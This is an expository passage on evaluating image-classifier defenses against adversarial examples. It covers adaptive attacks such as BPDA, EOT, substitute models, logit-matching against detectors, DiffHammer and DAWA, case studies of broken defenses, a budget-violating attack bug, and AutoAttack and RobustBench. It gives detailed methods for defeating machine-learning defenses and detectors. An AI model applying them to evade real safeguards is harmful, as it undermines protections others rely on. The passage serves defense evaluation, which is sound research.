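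Restarts cannot replace averaging, because each new run follows an equally noisy gradient. The original evaluation of ME-Net used restarts and BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack and measured 35% accuracy on the standard model and 50% on an adversarially trained one. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered these to 15% and 32%. The same network architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model weaker, probably because the attack used during training was too weak to produce good adversarial examples.

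Averaging the results of separate attacks doesn't work well either. Mixup inference blends the input image with up to 15 others and averages the resulting logits. Its designers ran several PGD attacks and averaged the resulting images, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending and averaging at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense.

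### Attacking a simpler version

An attacker can also build a nearly identical model without the part that makes the defense hard to attack, craft adversarial images against that model, and submit them to the real defense. The attack works better the more closely the substitute matches the real model. The usual black-box transfer attack instead uses an independently trained network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

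EMPIR, for example, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The vote has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. The average can disagree with the vote, as when one very confident network outweighs the other two. The attack still reduced the accuracy of the actual voting defense to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The designers' own attack had left accuracy at 13.5% with a perturbation budget more than three times as large.

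### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

A detector adds a second condition. The altered picture must make the classifier give a wrong answer and must also pass the detector. The obvious joint objective is a weighted sum:

joint objective = margin loss − λ · detector's suspicion score

If λ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but the detector rejects the picture. If it is too large, the picture passes the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly. Each added term makes this balance harder to find. One detection paper's attack combined four terms, two of which needed BPDA, and performed poorly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA helps only when the objective is already almost differentiable.

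That detector accepts a picture only if it meets two conditions: noise barely changes the model's output, and a few gradient steps are enough to change the answer. The designers assumed that no adversarial example could meet both. Tramèr and colleagues dropped the joint objective, made a high-confidence adversarial example with PGD, and searched along the line between it and the original picture. If noise hardly affected the current point but changing the answer took too many steps, they moved the point toward the original. If few steps were enough but noise affected the point too much, they moved it away from the original. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the pictures.

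Copying the features of an ordinary picture can also avoid the weighting problem. *The Odds Are Odd*, another of the thirteen defenses, compares a picture's logits with and without added noise. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. They had even attacked it with EOT, which makes an adversarial example withstand noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector's score depends on two things, how easily noise changes the answer and how confident the model is. PGD pushes confidence abnormally high, and EOT doesn't correct that. Attacks that look for the smallest change leave the picture so close to the boundary between classes that noise changes the answer. Their own attack picks an unmodified picture of another class and minimizes

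(distance between the logits of the altered picture and those of the chosen picture)²

The classifier's confidence in the altered picture then matches its confidence in a normal one. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the new objective over noise reduced the detection rate to 0%, lower than the rate for unmodified pictures.

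Newer work on detectors includes such attacks from the start. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, on pictures that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The system rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer, with thresholds that reject about 5% of unmodified pictures. They then attacked both networks jointly on CIFAR-10. Of the pictures that fooled the classifier, about 57% also passed the verifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 95.6% passed at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0.

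The ℓ∞ result was nearly the same for two attacks that were not used to train the verifier, so the verifier had learned to do more than recognize one attack. The ℓ2 result is harder to interpret because a budget of 3.0 changes the type of attack and also makes it stronger. An image within 8/255 of the original in ℓ∞ distance is at most about 1.7 away in ℓ2 distance.

### Three rounds of broken defenses

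The case for adaptive attacks rests largely on three studies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers at that time included an adaptive attack.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Designers had tried an adaptive attack on about a third of the defenses from that period. The table gives each defense's accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, using the paper's own threat model. Where designers proposed adding adversarial training, the table gives the result without that training.

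| Method | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces color values with rows of digits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances to neighboring examples | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
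| PixelDefend | Moves the picture to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made against another network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the last two defenses much below what their papers claimed. The 15% accuracy is for a perturbation budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, and that paper had claimed only 16%.

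By 2020 designers had largely accepted that they should test their defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all of the thirteen defenses they studied came with an adaptive evaluation, though their account describes three papers without one. They still weakened all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams that designed the defenses checked the results and agreed, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, so the sample is not random, but they did not drop any after seeing the results.

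The k-winners-take-all defense deliberately makes the gradient useless. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs are kept, which makes the loss jump. The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. They tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy.

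Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated without reliably improving, and the few adversarial examples seemed to appear by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the color range. The gradient on a flat stretch contains no information about the next jump, so they estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations around the current picture at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, and from 13.1% to 0% for the version without adversarial training. The attack needs about two million evaluations of the model per picture, but the threat model doesn't limit computation.

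The other example uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and the defense trains a separate network to predict each digit. If the codewords are 0110 for cat and 1010 for dog, the first network should output 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The defense answers with the class whose codeword is closest to the combined outputs. The designers expected the networks to learn such different tasks that one small change to an image would not fool enough of them to change the answer. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

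They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and took the decline in accuracy with growing budgets as evidence against gradient masking. But at that budget an attacker can make every picture the same gray, so the attack must have been flawed. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that each network's output passed through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then softmax, and another logarithm in the loss. Rounding errors in this chain corrupted the gradient.

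The attack omitted the squeezing function and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. These changes alone lowered accuracy to less than 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, restarting five times and keeping any success along the way brought it below 5%. The attack uses no new techniques, and most of the gain came from reading the code.

### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

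PixelDefend and Defense-GAN tried to clean a picture before classifying it, using a model of what natural pictures look like. Athalye and colleagues found that Defense-GAN's generative network could itself produce adversarial examples, which even a perfect cleaner would leave unchanged. The actual cleaner was imperfect, which is why the defense kept 55% accuracy under their attack.

Diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, revived the idea. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds a moderate amount of random noise to the submitted picture, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise was meant to mask the much smaller adversarial change, and the diffusion model was then meant to restore a natural picture of the same thing. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture.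 In tests reported in *ADBM* (2024), robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell as the noise increased.

An attack on this process must compute a gradient through a long chain of network evaluations, each of which may add randomness. That takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can vanish, explode or be inaccurate. BPDA avoids this by treating the cleaning process as the identity, but this discards information about how the cleaner responds to changes in its input. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analyzed the methods then in use and recommended a more reliable evaluation. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient in segments and adds a loss at intermediate stages of the cleaning. Spreading that loss over the whole process worked better than adding it only at the beginning or end, and the attack beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin.

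*ADBM* built on this work with plain PGD, the exact gradient through the full process, and many EOT draws. To save memory, the attack stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. With 100 cleaning steps, DiffPure kept 45.83% robust accuracy with one method of removing noise and 41.21% with another. Clean accuracy was 90.49% and 93.50%, respectively.

These figures may still be too high, because EOT's averaging works only if most random draws share a weakness, as Wang, Fu and colleagues point out in *DiffHammer*, a 2024 conference paper. Suppose raising a color value fools the model on 60% of draws and lowering it fools the model on the other 40%, with slopes of +1 and −2. The average slope is −0.2, so EOT lowers the value and fools the model on 40% of draws, when raising it would have fooled the model on 60%.

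DiffHammer alternates between estimating how likely each draw is to belong to the largest group with a common weakness and averaging the draws' gradients, weighted by those probabilities. To save time, it combines the gradients at the cleaned pictures and sends the result back through the cleaning process of only one representative draw.

Wang and colleagues also count success differently. Because an attacker may be able to resubmit a picture until it works, they report both the accuracy averaged over draws and the accuracy when one wrong answer among repeated submissions counts as a failure. These are their CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure with ε = 4/255, half the usual budget:

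| Attack | Average over draws | Correct on every submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| PGD with EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

DiffHammer lowers the robustness figures by three to six points more than PGD does, while requiring DiffPure to classify a picture correctly every time lowers them by about 30. Part of that 30-point drop is not due to any attack, since the same requirement lowers DiffPure's accuracy on unmodified pictures by more than 14 points. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of pictures fooled DiffPure on some random draws but not others, and that testing each picture once overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points.

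In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute both the idea behind the defense and its reported robustness figures. They argue mathematically that a gradient attack through the full process effectively targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier. The attack steers the diffusion model into producing an adversarial picture, so the attacker's original change doesn't have to survive the cleaning. They blame the high early figures on inaccurate gradients and on tests that cleaned each picture only once, and report that the defense collapses when an evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

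"Collapses" may be too strong a word for some settings, since *ADBM*'s figures of 41% to 46% are far above those of an undefended network. But diffusion purification no longer looks competitive on this test. Even without counting repeated submissions, DiffPure's average of 66.62% at 4/255 is below the 73.71% that the top model on RobustBench keeps at twice that budget. The two figures come from different attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

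### Dummy classes

Dummy-class defenses, which are more recent, have usable gradients but make the standard attack objective wrong. They give a ten-class classifier twenty outputs by adding a dummy class for each original one, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". The model is trained to classify unmodified pictures of cats as "cat" and adversarial ones as "dummy cat", but when it is in use, it reports both as "cat".

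Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. An ordinary attack tries to make any other logit exceed the one for cat, and the easiest to raise is dummy cat. If it reaches 2 for cat and 4 for dummy cat, the usual margin loss is positive and the attack appears to have succeeded, but the defense still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker must satisfy

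(larger of the logits for cat and dummy cat) − (highest logit of any other class) < 0

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, push down both logits at once. Their loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy for cat and for dummy cat. The weight on cat is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · (logit of cat − logit of dummy cat)))

and dummy cat gets the rest. With c = 2, which is close to their best setting, α is 98% at the start of the example. It falls to 2% once dummy cat leads by 2, so the attack turns to whichever logit currently protects the answer. Switching abruptly between the two worked less well than this gradual shift.

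They tested three adversarially trained versions of the defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps and DAWA 1,000.

| Training method, with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

On the first model, DAWA needed only three steps to beat AutoAttack's final result, even though AutoAttack ran for thousands more, so the choice of objective explains nearly all of the difference. One of the paper's charts gives somewhat different values for this model, 56.80% for AutoAttack and 26.42% for DAWA, but the gap is about the same. With dummy classes, the first model also seems weaker than ordinary adversarial training, which keeps more than 40% on similar networks.

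### Can a defense ever pass?

Designers of defenses can fairly object that this test has no end. Nobody can list in advance the attacks that a defense must withstand, and someone with more time or a better idea may later overturn a robustness result.

Tramèr and colleagues answer that a fixed set of attacks would be a worse test, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Dummy classes are an example, whether or not their designers intended it, since they do well against a fixed set by making its attacks optimize the wrong objective. A list of required attacks would reward such designs, and real attackers would have no reason to keep to the list.

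The objection also overstates what a defense has to do. A claim such as "47% at 8/255" means only that no attack lowers accuracy below 47%, so some attacks can still succeed on some images. Adversarial training met this standard in Athalye and colleagues' study. Later attacks have lowered the figure by a few points rather than to zero.

In practice, evaluators stop when further effort no longer changes the result. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of the integrated version of the defense with one detector per class from 30% to 11%, then gave four reasons to think a better attack would not lower it much further. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, its gradients looked meaningful, their own attack was simple, and doubling the steps to 200 with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The last reason is the most useful because another team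 can repeat the test. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense later showed that meaningful-looking gradients are weak evidence.

Part of the objection still holds, because an adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the defense. If one team spends a month attacking one defense and another team spends an afternoon on a second, the second may look more robust for that reason alone.

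## A complete evaluation, from the claim to the corrected figure

The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense was fully evaluated within six months. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed it in *Ensemble everything everywhere* in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues published an attack on it in November, Fort found an error in that attack in December, and the corrected figures followed in February 2025.

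### How the defense works

A person sees an object as a series of slightly different images, because the eye makes tiny movements all the time and its resolution falls off away from the center of the visual field. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitate this by making four copies of each CIFAR picture, resizing them to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and then scaling them all back to 32. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. The network receives the four copies stacked as 12 color channels instead of three.

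For most of their models, they started from ResNet152, a standard deep network with weights already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers to fit the new input and the CIFAR classes, then trained the network on CIFAR for a few epochs (passes through the training images) at a low learning rate.

The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. For each layer, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier that predicts the class from that layer's output. When they attacked the final answer of a ResNet152 on 128 pictures, only the last few layers' predictions changed much. Attacks on early, middle or late layers likewise did most of their damage in that part of the network. One network can therefore supply a committee of predictors. But the experiment shows only that an attack aimed at one layer leaves the others mostly intact, and an attacker who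 knows about the committee can target all of them at once.

CrossMax, the voting rule, combines the committee's predictions. Averaging the logits would let an attacker win by making a single predictor extremely confident. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any predictor gave that class.
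3. Score each class by the median of what remains, and answer with the highest-scoring class.

Suppose three predictors classify a picture of a cat, and an attack has badly fooled the third. Each cell gives the values for cat, dog and ship.

| Predictor | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3, 1, −1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Second | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
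| Third | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −9 |

The average logits are 1.7 for cat, 4.7 for dog and 0 for ship, so averaging wrongly picks dog. The CrossMax scores are 0, −1 and −2, so CrossMax still picks cat. For a committee of layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the median with a high-ranking value, such as the third-highest, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. Both subtractions seem to matter. On a committee of ten separate networks at ε = 4/255, the full rule kept 22% robust accuracy, while dropping either subtraction or reversing their order left 4% or less.

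CrossMax also makes the gradient much less useful to an attacker. In the example, the cat score is 0 because the first two predictors subtract their cat logit from itself, so its gradient is also zero. The dog score is the second predictor's dog logit minus its cat logit. The gradient of the margin between cat and dog therefore depends on only one of the three predictors, and it changes abruptly when the median moves to another. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, since it keeps changing the attacker's target. But the k-winners-take-all defense also made the gradient change abruptly, and adversarial examples against it still existed.

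### Why it looked credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, which runs two attacks. Their strongest models combine three separately trained networks, each of which combines predictions from several of its own layers. The table also gives the best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the time.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks | Best on RobustBench |
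| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, no adversarial training | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, light adversarial training | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% | 42.67% |

The leading CIFAR-10 models all depended on adversarial training, which takes a great deal of computation, so nearly matching them without it would have been a remarkable result.

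The reported figures are higher than the accuracy after both attacks, which looks impossible if robust accuracy counts only the images that survive every attack. Randomness likely explains this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the network's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images again, and an image that fooled the model during the attack may not fool it on the next draw. Counting every success during the attack is closer to the usual per-image rule. By that count, the lead over RobustBench's best model disappears on CIFAR-10 and shrinks from nearly nine points to less than one on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from only 128 images, so the 78.13% has a sampling error of about seven points either way.

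The other argument was that the gradients looked meaningful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan relied on what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret. They altered photographs by running 400 gradient steps toward a chosen class with a budget of 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack added an edge down its middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. They also generated pictures from a blank image for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, while an adversarially trained model that had led the CIFAR-100 ranking produced only suggestive patterns. The altered photographs are striking, but their budget was 16 times the one in the robustness claim.

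Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by taking a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training and replacing the ranked value in the last step of CrossMax with a plain average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that if the ranking step had been masking the gradient, removing it should have destroyed most of the robustness. But the 19-point drop is weak evidence against masking, because a model also loses measured robustness when it stops masking its gradients. Both versions also kept the random inputs, and they were tested with the randomized version of AutoAttack at its default settings rather than with attacks designed for them.

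### Attacking it step by step

The loss surface was spiky, and the unit-test score was 60%, well below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require. Both results suggested that the search was weak, so Zhang and colleagues built a stronger one from standard techniques. They measured accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, over ten runs.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% |
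| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| EOT added | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |
| Best of both attacks on each image | 10.9% |

Plain PGD with enough steps already did better than AutoAttack by almost eight points. A long run averages out some of the noise from the random inputs.

The CrossMax voting rule had made the gradient unreliable, so the transfer step computed the adversarial images on the same network without that rule. This alone lowered accuracy by 21 points.

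EOT averaged out more of the noise and lowered accuracy by another five points. That drop doesn't capture the full contribution of randomness to the defense's apparent robustness, because the 500 steps had already averaged out some of the noise. EOT might also have lowered accuracy by a different amount if Zhang and colleagues had added it before the transfer step.

Tuning then lowered robust accuracy by another 16 points, more than EOT had. An evaluator who stopped after the transfer and EOT steps would have had a reasonable adaptive attack that addressed each cause of gradient masking, but would still have reported more than twice the final figure. Taking the better of two attacks on each image lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points more, so the two attacks succeed on nearly the same images. This suggests that similar attacks would lower the figure little further, although both could share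 a weakness.

The final figure is fairly imprecise because it comes from only 100 images. The same attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set could plausibly leave accuracy anywhere from 6% to 19%, and repeating the runs on the same images does not narrow that range. This is precise enough to reject the claimed 62%, but not to tell whether the defense is better or worse than another one at 15%.

The result also covers only the model that Zhang and colleagues could get. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger, adversarially trained models, so nobody else has tested or refuted the 78.13% claim. But there is little reason to believe it, because it rests on the same AutoAttack test that overstated the released model's robustness by about 50 points. The larger models' light adversarial training also used FGSM, which had left Mądry and colleagues' network defenseless against PGD.

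### The attack that broke its own rules

The first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported even lower accuracy, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Those figures were wrong because many of the pictures had been altered far more than the budget allowed.

Fort (2025) describes how he found the problem in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He tried to reproduce the attack with his own program, which tracked the size of the changes, but could not get consistent results. He then read the attackers' code in a private repository. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. That is legitimate, but each round also mistakenly measured its budget from that image instead of from the original.

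Take a color value that starts at 100. In the first round it may rise to 108. The second round should keep it between 92 and 108, but the faulty code allowed anything from 100 to 116, and the third round could raise it to 124. After n rounds, the change could be as large as

n × 8/255

which is 160/255 after 20 rounds. When Fort ran the code, the largest changes after the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels. One of the pictures it produced had a change of about 83 levels, and the noise in it is plain to see. In the last few rounds the attack could erase the original picture altogether, so a "success" there showed nothing about the defense.

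The error was that the loop calling the PGD function passed it the wrong picture. The function itself was correct. Every picture it returned was within 8 levels of the one it received, so testing it alone would have revealed no fault.

Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologized publicly two days later. The team then fixed the attack and revised the paper, changing the figures from 4% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They also dropped the subtitle *Ensemble Everything Everywhere Is Not Robust* and retitled the paper more neutrally as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

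The correction changed the figures much more than the conclusion. The claim that almost no robustness remained was false, but most of the robustness AutoAttack had measured was still gone, and the defense still did far worse than ordinary adversarial training.

### How much robustness is left

Fort accepts that the defense is vulnerable to attacks within the budget, but maintains that its remaining robustness is "non-trivial". He ran his own adaptive attack on a stronger model than Zhang and colleagues had used, which took predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet152. The model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

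This figure is preliminary and comes from the defense's own designer, Fort, who gives neither the number of images nor the details of the attack. It does not contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues measured, since the models and attacks differ. If his figure is close to 20%, it also supports the main finding against the defense, because it is less than half the 46% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported for a single ResNet152 with a committee of layers.

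Fort's more interesting objection is about what counts as a successful attack. He noticed that when a correctly limited attack fooled the strong model, the picture often looked different to people too. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes. Like the model, most of them saw a road in the picture originally labelled "house" and a mountain in the one labelled "sea". If a picture now looks like a road, it is questionable to call the model's answer an error. Fort concludes that evaluators should ask whether a change has altered what people see before they count it against the model.

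Zhang and colleagues also found some interpretable changes, so the effect seems real. Its size is unknown because Fort chose the two pictures, the audience had only a few classes to pick from, and CIFAR pictures are so small that people may misread some of the originals. A proper test would show people a random sample of original and altered pictures, without telling them which is which, and compare the error rates.

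The effect would also have to be very common for the original claim to hold. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 10.9%, or by 78 images out of 100. To bring accuracy back to 62%, people would have to agree with the model's new answer on about 51 of those 78, and two examples from a lecture are not enough to show that they would.

### Checking the pictures separately

Nearly all the usual checks test whether an attack is too weak. An attack that exceeds its budget passes most of them easily, since it beats FGSM and black-box attacks and keeps improving with more steps. It also gives the evaluators the result they expect, so they have little reason to look for a fault. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every successful picture obeys the threat model, so the withdrawn 4% was not a valid bound.

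The remedy is to save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues did for their revised figures. Such a script should share no code with the attack, or it may repeat the same mistake. A good one would do the following:

1. Load the original pictures from the dataset, not from the attack's memory.
2. Find the largest change to any color value in each saved picture, and check that it is at most 8/255 and that all values are valid.
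3. Replace any picture that fails this check with the original, so that it counts as a failed attack.
4. Run the unmodified defense on the pictures, with new random draws, and compare its answers with the correct labels.

The first step would have exposed this error. The attack used the wrong image as the original, so a distance measured inside the loop could have come out as 8 levels every time.

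Saving a picture as a JPEG changes its color values, which can push it over the budget or make the attack fail. Rounding to whole color levels keeps the picture within the budget, because the original values and the limit of 8 are whole numbers, but it can undo an attack that barely works. The evaluator should therefore round before counting successes, or save the exact values and allow a tiny tolerance for the computer's rounding.

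Looking at a few of the pictures also helps, because anyone can see a change of 83 levels. Publishing them lets other people repeat the check without running the attack, whereas Fort could repeat it only by obtaining the code. The script takes negligible compute. For 100 images with ten random draws each, it needs 1,000 forward passes, while one run of 500-step PGD on the same images needs 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes.

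## Using a standard attack suite and automating the rest

Two teams spent about six months on the full evaluation of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense. Nobody can spend that much effort on every published defense, so for most, the only robustness figures come from the designers, who pick the attack and its settings. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that it had become very difficult to judge a new defense without an independent test. Even papers that tried to follow the published advice on evaluation could get it wrong. Croce and Hein thought this was because no procedure worked reliably without tuning for each defense.

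Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to fill this gap. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, and the evaluator supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget. This makes results from different papers comparable, and a designer can no longer inflate a result by picking a poor step size, deliberately or by accident. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

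### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that every earlier attack failed to break. The final figure therefore counts an image as robust only if none of the attacks breaks it.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss has one run of 100 steps and sets its own step size.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss has nine runs of 100 steps, each toward a different wrong class. If there are more than nine wrong classes, it uses the nine with the highest logits on the original picture.
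3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a target class, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and uses the gradients of the logits to head for it. It also has nine runs of 100 steps.
4. Square Attack is black-box and uses no gradients. It changes patches of the picture at random, reads the model's scores, and keeps a change if it helps. It has one run of 5,000 queries.

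Croce and Hein chose such different attacks because one that works well on most models can fail badly on a particular defense. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031:

| Defense | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
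| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within half a point of each other, so the choice among them hardly mattered. On k-winners-take-all, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack alone came close to the combined result. On bilateral adversarial training, the combined figure was almost two points below that of the best single attack because the attacks succeeded on different images. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. FAB trailed the best attack by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD with cross-entropy by 89.

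### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and compared the results with the figures in the original papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of these. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than reported. The original evaluation of that model used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

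The errors in the original papers fell into two groups by size. The main results include 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. On 16 of these, AutoAttack's figure was within six points of the published one, a gap that a sound but slightly weak attack would produce. On the other nine, it was more than 11 points lower. Adversarial interpolation training, for example, fell from a reported accuracy of 68.7% to 36.45%. The much older network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the ranking of the two defenses reversed.

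For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary between classes that the next random draw is likely to undo its success. All nine randomized models they tested were weaker than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. Two were versions of ME-Net, the defense that deletes and reconstructs pixels. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.2% on the standard version and 26.3% on the adversarially trained one, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for ME-Net reduced it to 15% and 32%. A general suite can therefore match an adaptive attack on some defenses, though the two teams may not have tested identical models.

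Models with proofs of robustness offer a rare way to check how close AutoAttack gets to a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. The true figure lies between these, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 points. On an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. Both models were trained to make the proofs possible, which may also have made them easier to attack, so AutoAttack may be less precise on other models.

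### What RobustBench accepts

An earlier site called RobustML collected claims about defenses and relied on other researchers to send in evaluations, which did not happen often enough. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack the default test for RobustBench, so that every entry has at least one independent figure. To keep that figure meaningful, they accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

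- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. Defenses that round the input fail this condition, and they need either BPDA, which is hard to standardize, or gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker.
- The classifier contains no randomness. Averaging gradients is often enough against random defenses but not always, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition when the answer can change between runs.
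- The classifier does not run an optimization loop each time it classifies a picture. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These conditions exclude thermometer encoding, DiffPure and the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their randomized defense's results with the best on RobustBench, but the models there had passed a test not meant for randomized defenses.

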